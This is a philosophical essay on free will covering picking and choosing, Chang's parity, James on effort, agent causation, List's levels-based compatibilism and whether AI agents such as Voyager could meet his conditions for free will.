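In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. According to the definition quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which option she takes. She picks when she has no preference among the options but would rather have one than none. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of identical-looking sweets from which you may take only one. She quoted Leibniz's remark that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice needs a reason. If Leibniz was right, you can still take a sweet, but you would be picking it rather than choosing it.

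In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from following a hunch, giving in to a brute desire and tossing a coin. Someone with a hunch suspects that one option is better, and someone with a brute desire wants one more than the others, but a person who picks does neither. Someone who tosses a coin still has to pick which option will be heads. Stone concludes that picking and choosing require different kinds of justification. Ruth can defend choosing a coat by saying what is better about it, but to defend picking a sweet, she need only say that the sweets were all alike and that she wanted one.

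Picking is a real but small exception to the claim that reasons determine what an agent does. Ruth's beliefs and desires determine that she will take a sweet, but not which one. Perhaps the position of her hand or a slight fluctuation in her nerves determines that. Many brain experiments have used arbitrary choices like this one, but drawing conclusions about important decisions from such cases would be risky.

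### Careers that are neither better, worse nor equal

Ruth's sister Anna can become a lawyer, which would give her financial security, or a philosopher, which would give her intellectual excitement. After a year of thought, she finds neither career better for her overall. Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that this is not another tie, using a test called the small-improvement argument.

Suppose the law firm offers Anna a slightly higher salary. Law with the higher salary is certainly better than law without it. Yet it would be quite reasonable for her to find that the rise does not settle the matter, and that law is still not better than philosophy. The argument then goes as follows:

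1. Law is neither better nor worse than philosophy as a career for Anna.
2. Law with the higher salary is better than law.
3. Law with the higher salary is not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy.
5. So law and philosophy are not equally good.

By contrast, if Anna were torn between two identical jobs, an extra hundred pounds a year at one would settle her choice.

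If the argument is sound, no ordinary utilities can represent how good the careers are for Anna. Suppose law has a utility of 70. Philosophy must also have 70, since it is neither better nor worse. If the rise brings law up to 71, law should then be better than philosophy, but it is not. Expected utility theory requires a number for each outcome, so she cannot use it to decide what to do.

Chang accepts that ignorance makes some choices hard, and one career may be better without Anna knowing which. But Chang thinks the same pattern appears where ignorance is not a plausible explanation. Her example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You taste both and find neither better. You add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet. If you were enjoying one more, you would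 almost certainly know it.

Chang points out that we can often rank things without a common unit, so the lack of one doesn't show that security and excitement can't be ranked. For example, we know without any unit of well-being that a lifetime's achievement contributes more to a person's life than a slice of pie does. She concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". They can be "on a par", which means roughly that they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

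Two options can each be on a par with a third even though one of them is better than the other. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. Anna could therefore exchange the better-paid law job for philosophy, and later exchange philosophy for the law job at its original, lower salary. Neither exchange would be for something worse, but she would end up with the same law job at lower pay.

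Many philosophers prefer to explain hard cases by vagueness. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, lists John Broome and James Griffin among them. On their view, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than philosophy, just as it is indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. A small rise need not remove the indeterminacy. Chang objects that if the case were merely vague, Anna could reasonably settle it arbitrarily, whereas it seems wrong to choose a career by tossing a coin. But few people would object to tossing a coin to choose between the sorbet and the pie, which Chang thinks are also on a par. So our reluctance to toss a coin over careers may come partly from the higher stakes.

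### Creating a reason by committing oneself

Whether the careers are on a par or the comparison is vague, Anna's reasons do not determine which one she should choose. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing herself. She calls reasons that depend on an act of will "will-based" and all others "given". Intellectual excitement already gives Anna some reason to become a philosopher. If she puts her will behind it, Chang says, the same fact gives her a further reason, whose source is her will. Anna may then have more reason overall to choose philosophy than law.

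Chang compares making a commitment to stipulating what a word will mean. Someone who commits herself assumes that she can make something a reason, just as someone who stipulates a meaning assumes that she can give it to the word. Chang distinguishes commitments from promises. A promise needs someone else to accept it, and it creates a reason because of a general principle that people should do what they have promised. Anna can commit herself without telling anybody, and she can withdraw the commitment the next moment if she finds she can no longer stand behind it. Chang also denies that a commitment is just a strong desire, a plan or a belief about what is valuable.

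Chang lets given reasons constrain this power, since otherwise someone could give himself a reason to murder his neighbour. Anna does not have to use the power. She may drift into law because her friends are applying, without acting against any of her reasons. But Chang thinks a person who could only discover and obey reasons would lack a valuable kind of freedom.

It is harder to say why Anna committed to philosophy rather than law. Her given reasons did not favour philosophy, and her new reason cannot explain the commitment that created it. Perhaps her temperament and upbringing led her to it, in which case determinism could be true. If nothing explains why she committed to philosophy rather than law, her commitment seems open to the objection that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck.

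This is less of a problem for Chang than it sounds, because she does not claim that people are "first causes". Her theory is about what can justify a choice when the existing reasons do not, whereas the noise in the donkey's nerves explains only how it starts moving. A similar accident might get Anna to sign a contract, but it would not give her a reason to be glad she had signed it. A compatibilist can accept Chang's whole account. The account does conflict with the idea that reasons determine choices, but only up to the moment of commitment, because afterwards Anna's reasons favour one career.

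### James on effort

Anna's reasons leave her choice open. People also talk about will when they know what they ought to do but find it hard. James thought that most decisions take no effort. Often the arguments gradually come to favor one side, or grief or fear suddenly makes a person's more frivolous plans lose their appeal. But in some decisions, he wrote, a person keeps both options clearly in view and feels that she herself tips the balance, knowing what she is giving up.

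He summed up the case in which an ideal defeats a temptation in two lines. P is the strength of the propensity, such as a craving, I is the strength of the ideal, and E is the effort:

I < P

I + E > P

Suppose Karl is trying to give up drinking, and someone at a party offers him a glass of wine. If his craving has a strength of 10 and his wish to stay sober has a strength of 6, he will drink unless he adds an effort of more than 4. James therefore described moral action as "action in the line of the greatest resistance". He noticed that people speak of conquering their temptations, but cowards never claim to have conquered their courage.

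James thought that we apply this effort to our own attention. Leaving a glass on the table is physically no harder than picking it up, but it is hard to keep thinking about why one should leave it. A drinker can always find another description of what he is about to do: the wine is a new kind that he ought to try, somebody has already poured it, or it is Christmas. James thought that a drinker who can keep in mind that this is being a drunkard and nothing else is unlikely to remain one for long. An idea that fills the mind in this way leads to the act without further effort of will.

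For James, the problem of free will is whether earlier events and the ideas in a person's mind fix how much effort he makes. Suppose Karl makes an effort of 5 and refuses the wine. His will is free in James's sense if he could have made an effort of only 3 and drunk it, with his thoughts, the state of his brain and everything else the same.

James believed that psychology could never answer this question, just as watching him walk home could not show whether he might have taken the other street. To prove that Karl could not have made a different effort, a psychologist would have to measure everything that led up to it and derive an effort of exactly 5 from known laws, which James thought people could never do. He kept his ethical reasons for believing in freedom out of the book. He thought psychologists could safely assume determinism in their work, because a free effort would only hold an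 idea in the mind slightly longer or more intensely, a difference too small ever to calculate.

The psychologist Theodor Lipps explained the feeling of effort deterministically. In his view, the feeling shows that two existing forces are cancelling each other out, as when two teams pull hard on a rope that barely moves, not that an extra force has arrived. Karl's wish to be sober and his craving are both his own, but he identifies with the larger group of ideas, so he calls its pull "my effort" and the other side "resistance". James admired the simplicity of this account and saw no scientific need to reject it.

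If Lipps is right, E is not a separate quantity, and the numbers for I and P were wrong because they left out some of the ideas on Karl's side. This is hard to test, since nobody can measure an ideal and a craving separately and then check whether something else was needed. The feeling that one could have tried harder is not much help, since James admitted that people also feel they could have done otherwise when they decide without effort, and he thought the feeling was surely a delusion in those cases.

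### Whether we can feel the will at work

James also doubted that the feeling of physical effort is an experience of the will acting on the body. He quoted an experiment by the neurologist David Ferrier. If you stretch out your arm, hold your forefinger as if on the trigger of a pistol, and pretend to pull without moving the finger, you will feel that you are exerting energy. But you will also notice that you are holding your breath and tensing your chest. If you keep breathing normally, the feeling disappears until the finger really moves. Ferrier concluded that the feeling comes from muscles that are already at work.

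James argued that people cannot sense how much effort they send out to their muscles, and he cited a patient who could move his arms but had no sensation in them. Two doctors gave the patient three bottles to lift, two weighing 350 grams and one, full of mercury, weighing 1,850. He could not see or hear any difference between them, and in two series of six trials he always judged them equally heavy. If people could sense the effort they send out, he should have noticed that one bottle needed far more of it.

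Much earlier, the French philosopher Maine de Biran had argued, against Hume, that we experience our own power to act and not only one event followed by another. According to Dunham, in *On the Experience of Activity*, James rejected this view for most of his career but changed his mind between 1906 and 1908. Dunham thinks James had relied on an unfair summary by the philosopher Charles Renouvier. Biran meant that we are aware of moving our own bodies against their inertia, and that this awareness persists even as the muscles begin to ache. He considered it more direct than the feeling of muscle strain, which he never claimed was the experience of willing.

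Even if Biran was right, this awareness would not show whether the will is free from earlier causes. Ruth might directly experience herself raising her arm without knowing whether something had caused her to raise it.

### The agent as a cause

Most philosophers now think that causes are events. When a stone hits a window, the impact causes the window to break. On Davidson's view, Karl's desire to cheer up his uncle caused his visit in the same general way. Believers in agent causation think that a person can also cause something herself, without any event or state within her causing it.

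In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that a cause, in the strict sense, is a being that has the power to produce an effect and also the power not to. On his view, a free person causes what she wills, and her motives are more like advice than like pushes. Pasnau quotes the philosopher James Van Cleve as saying that people in Reid's day took agent causation for granted and regarded causation by events as a dubious novelty of Hume's.

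Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in "Human Freedom and the Self" (1964). He argued that if earlier events cause an act, the person could not have done otherwise, and that if nothing causes it, nobody is responsible for it. The remaining possibility is that the person causes it. Chisholm borrowed an example from Aristotle in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. Events in the man's brain make his hand move, but in a free act, the man himself causes at least one of those brain events, and no other event causes it. Chisholm said that each of us then has a power that some would attribute only to God, the power to move things without being moved by anything else.

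Timothy O'Connor's version, in *Persons and Causes* (2000), gives reasons a clearer role. On his account, a person directly causes an intention to do something for the sake of a particular goal. If Anna wants intellectual excitement and forms the intention to study philosophy to get it, her desire explains her choice, even though it did not produce the choice and she could have chosen law. McKay says in *Is Agent Causation Possible?* (2022) that O'Connor, Randolph Clarke and William Rowe brought back Reid's idea to answer the objection that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck.

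### Broad's objection about timing

The best-known objection to agent causation comes from the philosopher C. D. Broad. Suppose Ruth picks up her umbrella at 8.15. If an event caused this, such as a clap of thunder a second earlier, the time of the cause helps to explain the time of the effect. But if Ruth herself was the whole cause, it is unclear why she picked up the umbrella at 8.15, since she was also there at 8.05 and the day before. Broad asked in 1934 how a cause could determine when something happens if it contained "no factor to which the notion of date has any application".

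Baron-Schmitt, who defends the view that causes are things rather than events, sets out the objection like this:

1. Something is the total deterministic cause of an event only if it determines whether and when the event occurs.
2. Things, including people, do not determine whether and when their supposed effects occur.
3. So things are not the total deterministic causes of their supposed effects.

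The conclusion applies only to deterministic causes, and Chisholm and O'Connor think that free choices are undetermined. McKay rejects Broad's objection for a related reason. Broad demands an explanation of why Ruth acted at 8.15 *rather than* at some other time, but someone who believes in undetermined choices need not accept that every free act has that kind of explanation. (McKay still thinks a slightly different objection refutes agent causation.) Similarly, physicists accept that a radium atom decayed even though they cannot explain why it decayed at one moment rather than another. But this comparison only partly helps Reid's followers, since nobody thinks the atom controls when it decays.

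The conclusion also applies only to total causes. Clarke proposed in 1993 that a person and her reasons cause a free act together. Ruth's noticing the dark sky at 8.14 could then be part of the cause and help explain when she acted. This answers Broad, but if her reasons and chance would have been enough for the same act, Ruth herself seems to add very little.

Baron-Schmitt attacks the first premise instead, arguing that even events would fail to meet its condition. On Davidson's account, one event causes another if a law connects suitable descriptions of them. The *fact* that a stone of a certain weight and speed hit a window just before noon, together with the law, determines that the window breaks at noon. The event by itself does not determine this. We can say something similar about things. The stone breaks the window, and facts about what the stone did determine when the window breaks.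 Likewise, Ruth makes the umbrella leave the stand, and the fact that she pulls at it at 8.15 determines when it leaves.

This is a good defence of the general idea that things can be causes, but it helps Chisholm less. It works most naturally if things always cause their effects *by doing something*, which Baron-Schmitt tentatively believes. Chisholm cannot agree, at least about free acts. If Ruth caused an event in her brain by doing something, her doing it would be an event that caused the brain event, and Chisholm says no event causes it. Baron-Schmitt suggests that if a thing could cause something without doing anything, its dispositions and surroundings might determine when the effect occurs. A libertarian cannot say that about free choices either, because she thinks those facts leave open what a person will do.

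### Whether agent causation only names the gap

Even if a person can cause something without doing anything else first, critics ask what we learn from being told that Ruth caused her choice. Suppose the same morning is replayed, and she takes her umbrella one time and leaves it the other. A believer in agent causation says that Ruth made the difference, but cannot point to anything about her beforehand that differed. Saying that she caused her choice may therefore leave unexplained why she chose one option over the other.

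Chisholm replied that this objection applies just as much to causation by events. He thought the only difference we can ultimately state between a spark that causes a fire and a spark that merely precedes one is that the first caused the fire. If we accept that answer for sparks, he argued, we should also accept it for people.

The two cases differ somewhat, however. We can test whether sparks cause fires by removing the spark and keeping the hay and the air, but we can't remove Ruth and keep her beliefs, desires and brain to see whether the choice still happens. We also couldn't tell from any number of replays whether she had caused her choices or they had merely occurred in her. Agent causation may still be possible, but these limits make it hard to see what could count as evidence for it.

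O'Connor would reply to the critics that it makes no sense to ask what gives a person control over causing an intention, because causing the intention is itself her control over the choice. This is a fair answer if people have the power to cause intentions in this way, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that they do. Van Inwagen does not think that agent causation would make the results of the replays look less like chance.

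Baron-Schmitt offers believers in agent causation a way to make it less mysterious. He thinks that nature is full of things that cause other things, so we need not treat people as an exception. A falling stone can be a cause, and so can a person who trips and knocks someone over, though she did not do it freely or even on purpose. Believers who accept this would have to give up the idea that agent causation is enough to make a choice free.

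## The view that choice is real at the level of the agent

People who believe in undetermined choices look for a gap in the chain of physical causes and say that either chance or the agent fills it. Some compatibilists think no gap is needed. On their view, even if every particle in Ruth's body follows exact laws, it can still be true that Ruth, as a person with beliefs and plans, could have taken her umbrella or left it.

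### The intentional stance

Suppose Karl has agreed to meet Ruth at the station at noon. Laplace's demon might calculate where Karl's body would be then from the state of every particle. No person can do this, but Ruth knows at once that Karl will be at the station, because she knows he wants to see her and believes she will be there.

Daniel Dennett called Ruth's method the intentional stance. We treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. For Dennett, if we can usefully predict much of a thing's behaviour from the intentional stance, that is enough for it to count as an intentional system.

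Dennett's definition seems to make agency depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List, who has developed the most detailed theory along these lines, instead treats success from the intentional stance as evidence of agency. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. List thinks we should believe in agents because they explain appointments, votes and purchases, just as physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move.

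### List's three conditions

According to List, a being has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals, guided by states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its mental states make the difference to what it does.

He thinks courts already work with something like this list. Before convicting someone of a planned murder, a judge would want to know whether the defendant had been sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion, but would not ask whether the defendant could break the laws of nature or had shaped his own character from birth.

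Some compatibilists drop the second condition, as Dennett did in *Elbow Room* (1984). His example was Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the authorities asked him to withdraw his criticism of the Church. Dennett thought that Luther chose freely even if he could not have chosen otherwise. List replies that Luther could have withdrawn the criticism, but only by betraying his values, which he was not willing to do.

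List also rejects the easier ways of reconciling this condition with determinism. On one of them, a person can do whatever she would do if she tried, but the example of the terror of snakes has already raised a problem for that view. A newer proposal is that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries. List (2012) objects in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that a pianist may be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata perfectly and still freeze at an audition. She keeps her general disposition, but there is little she can do at that moment to play better. List wants a person to be able to act otherwise in the very situation she is in, even if determinism is true.

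### One state of Ruth, two states of her atoms

List avoids this apparent contradiction by distinguishing two descriptions of the situation. The smallest version of his model has two moments. At the first, Ruth is standing at the door. She gives rain a credence of 0.3, dislikes getting wet, finds the umbrella a nuisance and has not made up her mind. Many arrangements of her atoms fit this description. Two of them, a1 and a2, differ only in the positions of a few molecules in one nerve cell. The laws of nature fix what follows from each arrangement, so a1 always leads to b, in which she has picked up the umbrella, and a2 always leads to c, in which she has left without it.

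| | Physical state, first moment | Physical state, second moment | Ruth, first moment | Ruth, second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a1 | b | A: undecided at the door | B: takes the umbrella |
| History 2 | a2 | c | A: undecided at the door | C: leaves it |

List calls a set of histories deterministic if any two that are the same up to some time are also the same afterward. The physical histories meet this definition, since they differ from the start and never branch. The histories in the last two columns do not meet it, because both begin with A and then diverge.

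He defines possibility in the same way. Something is possible at a given time if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual one up to that time. If Ruth's atoms are in state a1, then b is the only possible physical outcome. But both B and C are possible for Ruth, since both follow A in some history. *Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) calls this second kind of possibility agential.

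The model relies on two assumptions. The first is that Ruth cannot differ as an agent unless something physical also differs. Philosophers say that facts about agents *supervene* on physical facts. The second is that some physical differences do not change her as an agent, so many physical states can realise the same state of her as an agent. Most philosophers of mind would accept both assumptions, and neither requires physics to involve chance.

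State A includes everything Ruth believes and wants, as well as her visible surroundings. If both B and C are possible from A, her beliefs and desires do not fix what she does. List accepts this. Psychologists and decision theorists allow for weakness of will, which he takes to show that beliefs and preferences leave the choice open. He says that exact psychological laws leading from states like A to a single act would threaten free will, but equally exact laws about particles would not. He thinks psychologists are unlikely to find such laws, because genes, upbringing and social background have so far explained only part of the variation in how people behave.

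List is therefore a compatibilist about physical determinism but something like a libertarian about psychological determinism. He disagrees with Hobbes and Hume much more than his compatibilism suggests, since they thought that a person's motives settle her choice and that this doesn't threaten her freedom.

### What separates Ruth from a coin

The same model applies to a coin in the air. "Spinning, a metre above the floor" covers many physical states, some of which lead to heads and others to tails. List says his model can show how chance arises at a higher level in a deterministic world, much as it does in the statistical physics of gases. So having several possible futures doesn't distinguish Ruth from a coin. If taking the umbrella and leaving it are equally consistent with everything about her as a person, whichever she does can look like chance.

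List's first answer is that what is possible for a person differs from what is reasonable for her. Luther had two options, but only one fitted his convictions, so his choice was not a matter of chance. Decision theorists make the same distinction when they list the acts available to someone and then work out which are rational. This answer works well for Luther but helps less with Anna, whose reasons favour neither law nor philosophy, or with Ruth on a morning when she leaves the umbrella against her own judgement.

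The condition of causal control gives him a second answer, since a coin has no intentions that affect how it lands. List worked out his account of control with the philosopher Peter Menzies. A mental state is what they call a difference-making cause of an act if it passes two tests:

1. If the person had not had that mental state, she would not have performed the act.
2. If she had that mental state in other, similar circumstances, she would also perform the act.

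Suppose Ruth forms the intention to take her umbrella, and takes it. Her intention passes both tests, because she would have left the umbrella behind without it, and would have taken the umbrella again if she had the same intention on a similar morning.

The same tests apply to the exact state of her brain. Suppose 1,000 slightly different patterns of activity in her nerve cells would each amount to this intention, and she has number 412. Without it, she would most likely have had one of the other 999 and taken the umbrella anyway, so pattern 412 fails the first test. On this account, Ruth's intention made the difference, even though some pattern in her brain had to realise it. This fits with how we influence people: anyone who wants Ruth to take an umbrella will do better by showing her the forecast than by interfering with her nerve cells.

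The tests help List to show that Ruth's mind affects what she does, but they do not fully answer the worry about flukes. If she already had a firm intention in state A, the second test would require her to take the umbrella whether her atoms were in a1 or a2, and C would no longer be possible. Her options must therefore be open before she forms the intention, and she has control only after she forms it. List can explain why Ruth's act follows from her intention, but where her reasons do not favour one option, he cannot explain at the level of the agent why she formed that intention and not the other.

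### Whether the openness is only ignorance

Critics think List makes options look open only by leaving out detail. A weather map that shows only pressure and cloud may be consistent with both a wet afternoon and a dry one. But if the atmosphere is deterministic, the state of the air already determines which will happen, and both seem possible only because the map omits nearly everything about the air. Similarly, even if our description of Ruth fits both a1 and a2, her atoms are in one or the other, and if they are in a1, she is going to take the umbrella.

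*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) illustrates the objection with a video game. A player reaches a point where two outcomes seem open to her. The picture on the screen could have come from either of two program states, which lead to different outcomes. If she found out which state the program was in, she would rightly conclude that only one outcome was open to her.

List has argued that the Consequence Argument confuses the two levels, because it depends on whether a person has a choice about a physical fact. *No Easy Compatibilism* replies that this question makes perfect sense. Someone who presses a button at a particle collider, for example, may well have a choice about whether there is an electron in it. We can also state the argument entirely in physical terms. If nobody has a choice about whether Ruth's atoms end up in state b, and b guarantees that she takes the umbrella, then nobody has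 a choice about whether she takes it either.

To escape this conclusion, List has to do what other compatibilists do and let either the past or the laws of nature vary when we ask what someone could have done. In the toy model he varies the past, since Ruth can leave the umbrella only in a history that starts from a2. The objection is that he doesn't defend this choice. Gebharter (2019) goes further in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*. He builds a probabilistic model on assumptions he thinks List must accept, and in that model physical determinism does make it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

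List defends his choice of level by arguing that our best guide to what exists in any domain is our best theory of that domain. We believe in electrons because physicists cannot do without them, and economists, psychologists and historians likewise cannot do without agents who have options. For example, a shop may keep its prices down because its customers could go next door, even if none of them ever does. An economist who left out that option would predict the wrong prices, and nobody knows how to explain the prices by following the customers' particles. List concludes that options are as real as beliefs and desires, which physicists don't mention either.

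This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks only fundamental physics describes what is real, because that person would have to give up beliefs and desires as well as options. It also weakens the comparison with dice and weather. List can say that how a die lands really is a matter of chance at the level of dice, because our best theory of dice assigns chances to the faces.

But the explanations he relies on seem to require less than he claims. The economist's explanation requires that customers *would* go next door if the shop raised its prices, not that they could do so with the prices and their own wishes exactly as they are. Expected utility theory explains why Ruth takes the umbrella by comparing an expected loss of 1.5 with a loss of 1. The calculation has to include both acts, but the explanation would be just as good if someone with her beliefs and values were certain to take the umbrella.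 Scientists therefore have good reason to list several options for an agent, but this does not show that more than one was possible given everything about her as an agent.

On List's view, which options a person has also depends on how finely our best theory describes people. Suppose Ruth had slept well in a1 and badly in a2, and current psychology ignores the difference. If psychologists later found they needed to include it, state A would split in two. We might then have to say that Ruth never had the option of leaving the umbrella that morning. List would accept this, since he thinks science could in principle refute his view. But his view then makes a person's freedom depend on the limits of what psychologists can predict, which is uncomfortably close to what his critics allege.

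### What we leave out when we say that someone could have done otherwise

Ordinary speech gives List's view some support. The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued in 1977 that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, often unstated. A person can get from London to Paris by plane in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. Kratzer imagined a philosopher who tells a judge that a murderer could not have acted otherwise given the whole situation of the crime, including all his dispositions. The philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who was asking what the murderer could have done in view of only some aspects of the situation.

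Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, agrees that we need not hold every detail fixed. He points out that if we held the future fixed too, nothing would be possible except what actually happens, whether or not determinism is true. This is a problem for some incompatibilists, who think that the more facts we hold fixed, the closer we get to what is really possible. He adds that a compatibilist still needs a good reason for leaving facts out, and that our inability to know them is not good enough. If it were, people would become less free as scientists learned more.

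Knowles finds List's reasons inadequate and bases his own on how excuses work. "Anyone would have done the same in those circumstances" is a good excuse for a cashier who hands over money at gunpoint, because the circumstances are external to her. If they also included her values and desires, she would only be saying that anyone exactly like her would have done the same, which is not an excuse. Knowles therefore suggests that when we ask whether someone was free to act otherwise, we should hold their external situation fixed and let their psychology vary.

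On this proposal, Ruth could have left the umbrella because nothing outside her prevented it. This claim is more modest than List's and better answers the charge of ignorance, because it would remain true even if we knew the state of every atom in her body. It is also consistent with determination by reasons, since her beliefs and desires may have made it certain that she would take the umbrella. Neither proposal will satisfy someone who wants a choice that could go differently with nothing changed. Ruth would take the umbrella every time we restored a1, as List and Knowles would both agree.

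### Whether a machine could meet the conditions

List's argument about levels applies to anything we can describe both as a mechanism and as an agent, including some computer systems. Dennett described a person as an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless little robot. If mindless parts ruled out free will, people would not have it. So List applies the same three conditions to machines in his *Synthese* paper on AI. Any free will would belong to the whole system and not to the computer it runs on, just as we attribute choices to Ruth and not to her brain.

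List does not require the machine's algorithms to involve chance. A program may fix every operation in the machine's circuits while a description of the machine's goals and information leaves several actions open. An incompatibilist has to treat the machine that uses radium differently from the otherwise identical one that uses the digits of π, but List would say that either both have free will or neither does.

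List also does not require a free agent to be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol, for example, and orders a soft drink whenever he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still chooses the drink and could order wine.

List also requires that we can explain the system clearly better by treating it as an agent. This excludes a thermostat. We can say that it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it to be 20 degrees, but we can explain it completely by saying that a switch closes when the temperature drops below 20. He says the same about a simple chess program, which we could describe as searching for the best move, but also as following a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position. If a system is so complex that we can't in practice explain it without treating it as an agent, List thinks we have the same grounds for attributing free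 will to it as to people.

The chess program is a less clear case than the thermostat. Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, so nobody could write out the program's rule as a table. We would have to state it by mentioning what the program is trying to maximise, and List concedes in a footnote that this may not really remove choice from the description. The boundary also seems to depend on human limitations, since Laplace's demon could explain Ruth as easily as we explain a thermostat. List might answer that the patterns in Ruth's behaviour are real even if the demon does not need them. But the thermostat's behaviour has a pattern too, so he would need to say how rich a pattern has to be. He does allow that free will may come in degrees.

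### Voyager and the drones

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, uses List's conditions to argue that some existing systems have free will. He focuses on language model agents, in which a language model, a program trained to predict text, repeatedly reads a situation and outputs an action. The agents he discusses also have a memory and a way of making plans. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game *Minecraft*, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both meet all three conditions, because we can understand and predict what they do only by assuming that they make choices.

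The drone can't add much evidence because it comes from a thought experiment, whose inventor chose its properties. Voyager is a better example. Agents of this kind set themselves goals, break them down into plans and change the plans when something goes wrong. Voyager's current goal explains why it is digging better than the billions of numbers inside the language model do. It is less clear whether the goal passes List's second test, which requires the agent to act the same way in similar circumstances. Critics suspect that language models' apparent beliefs and goals shift with small changes of wording. List treats this as largely an empirical question.

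Martela calls what these agents have "functional free will" and distinguishes it from "physical free will". List disagrees with this terminology because it suggests that the functional kind is an inferior version of the real thing. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind. He is also more cautious than Martela about current systems, and says he wants to set out the criteria, not to decide which systems meet them.

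Martela and List also differ in emphasis about responsibility. Martela thinks that moral responsibility may begin to move from developers to AI agents, although he accepts that free will is not enough for it. List stresses that an agent must also be capable of moral thought. He thinks that great apes probably have free will in his sense, but nobody holds them legally responsible for what they do. He also does not think that free will requires consciousness, so he could attribute free will to a machine without supposing that it feels anything.

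In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) drops the requirement of alternative possibilities, as Dennett sometimes did. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas with their temperature, which controls the randomness of word selection, set to zero, so the same input should always produce the same output. Porter argues that the models still showed a form of free will because they revised their decisions in response to new considerations. This approach avoids List's difficulties about open options. But a revision is a response to reasons only if the content of the new consideration caused it, and a model may instead change its answer merely because somebody pressed it to think again.

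### More demanding conditions

Other writers set stricter conditions for free will than List does. In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), Keith Farnsworth argued that the main obstacle for present-day robots is that they are not what he calls Kantian wholes. The idea comes from Kant's account of living things, in which the parts produce and maintain one another and exist for the sake of the whole. A tree grows leaves that feed it, whereas a robot's parts come from a factory. One reason this matters is that an organism has something at stake in what it does, while a robot's goals may matter only to its owner. List could reply that this is a reason to doubt that a machine has interests of its own, but that whether it makes choices is a separate question.

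The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum defined free will in 2022 as "the ability to violate physics". No machine could have that ability, but neither could a person if the laws of physics have no exceptions, so we can't use the definition to decide whether machines lack anything that people have. The Blums describe *exercising* free will as choosing between two or more options, which is much closer to List's account. They think that an animal or a machine with the right kind of brain could do this. They also think that a deterministic machine could firmly believe in its own free will.

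Several other authors, including Krausová and Hazan in 2013 and Sanchis in 2018, connect free will with unpredictability. This is a poor test of choice, since a die is unpredictable but doesn't choose anything. List does choose his order, even though his friends can predict it because they understand his reasons. Requiring unpredictability would also make an agent's freedom depend on who was watching. A machine that used the digits of π would be free when a stranger watched it but not when its programmer did, even if it did the same thing both times.

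## Whether a determined choice can always be predicted

A machine that chose its actions using the digits of π would surprise a stranger but not its programmer. Even if determinism is true, however, knowing enough about a system does not guarantee a correct forecast when the system is shown the forecast. A deterministic device built from a few electrical parts can make every forecast shown to it false.

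A device has a red light and a green light. When someone enters a forecast of which light will come on, the device turns on the other one. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst asks what would happen if Laplace's demon had to enter the forecast. With its complete knowledge, the demon ought to be right, yet the wiring ensures that its forecast will be false. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Ruth could act like the device by leaving her umbrella behind to annoy Karl after he tells her he knows she will take it.

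Dorst points out that this is not strictly a paradox. It is logically impossible for all three of these to hold: the demon forecasts correctly, the device receives that forecast, and the device works properly. Philosophers disagree about why at least one must fail, and about whether the failure has anything to do with freedom.

### Popper and MacKay

Karl Popper published an early version of the argument in 1950. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper considered a predicting machine that is part of the physical world. Once another system gets information from the machine, that system's behaviour depends partly on what the machine does. The machine would then have to predict its own behaviour in order to predict the system's, and Popper argued that it could not. He relied partly on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough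 for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements.

The past can fix what a machine will do even if the machine cannot predict it. Popper's conclusion that even the world of classical physics is indeterministic therefore does not follow from a machine's inability to predict what it will do.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, applied a similar idea to people. Suppose Ruth's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and a scientist observes it without disturbing it. At eight o'clock he works out that she will take her umbrella at 8.15. He writes this down, tells her nothing, and is right. MacKay asked whether Ruth would have been correct to believe the forecast if she had seen it. If her beliefs depend on the state of her brain, believing the forecast would have changed the brain state it was based on, so it might no longer have held.

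The scientist could instead look for a forecast that would come true if Ruth believed it. But if its truth depended on her believing it, she would not be mistaken to reject it either. MacKay concluded that there is no forecast of her choice that she must accept unconditionally. Eclipse forecasts are different. The moon moves the same way whatever anyone believes, so everyone who accepts the astronomer's data and theory has to accept the date. MacKay thought this test could distinguish voluntary acts, such as choosing between porridge and prunes, from involuntary ones, such as sneezing.

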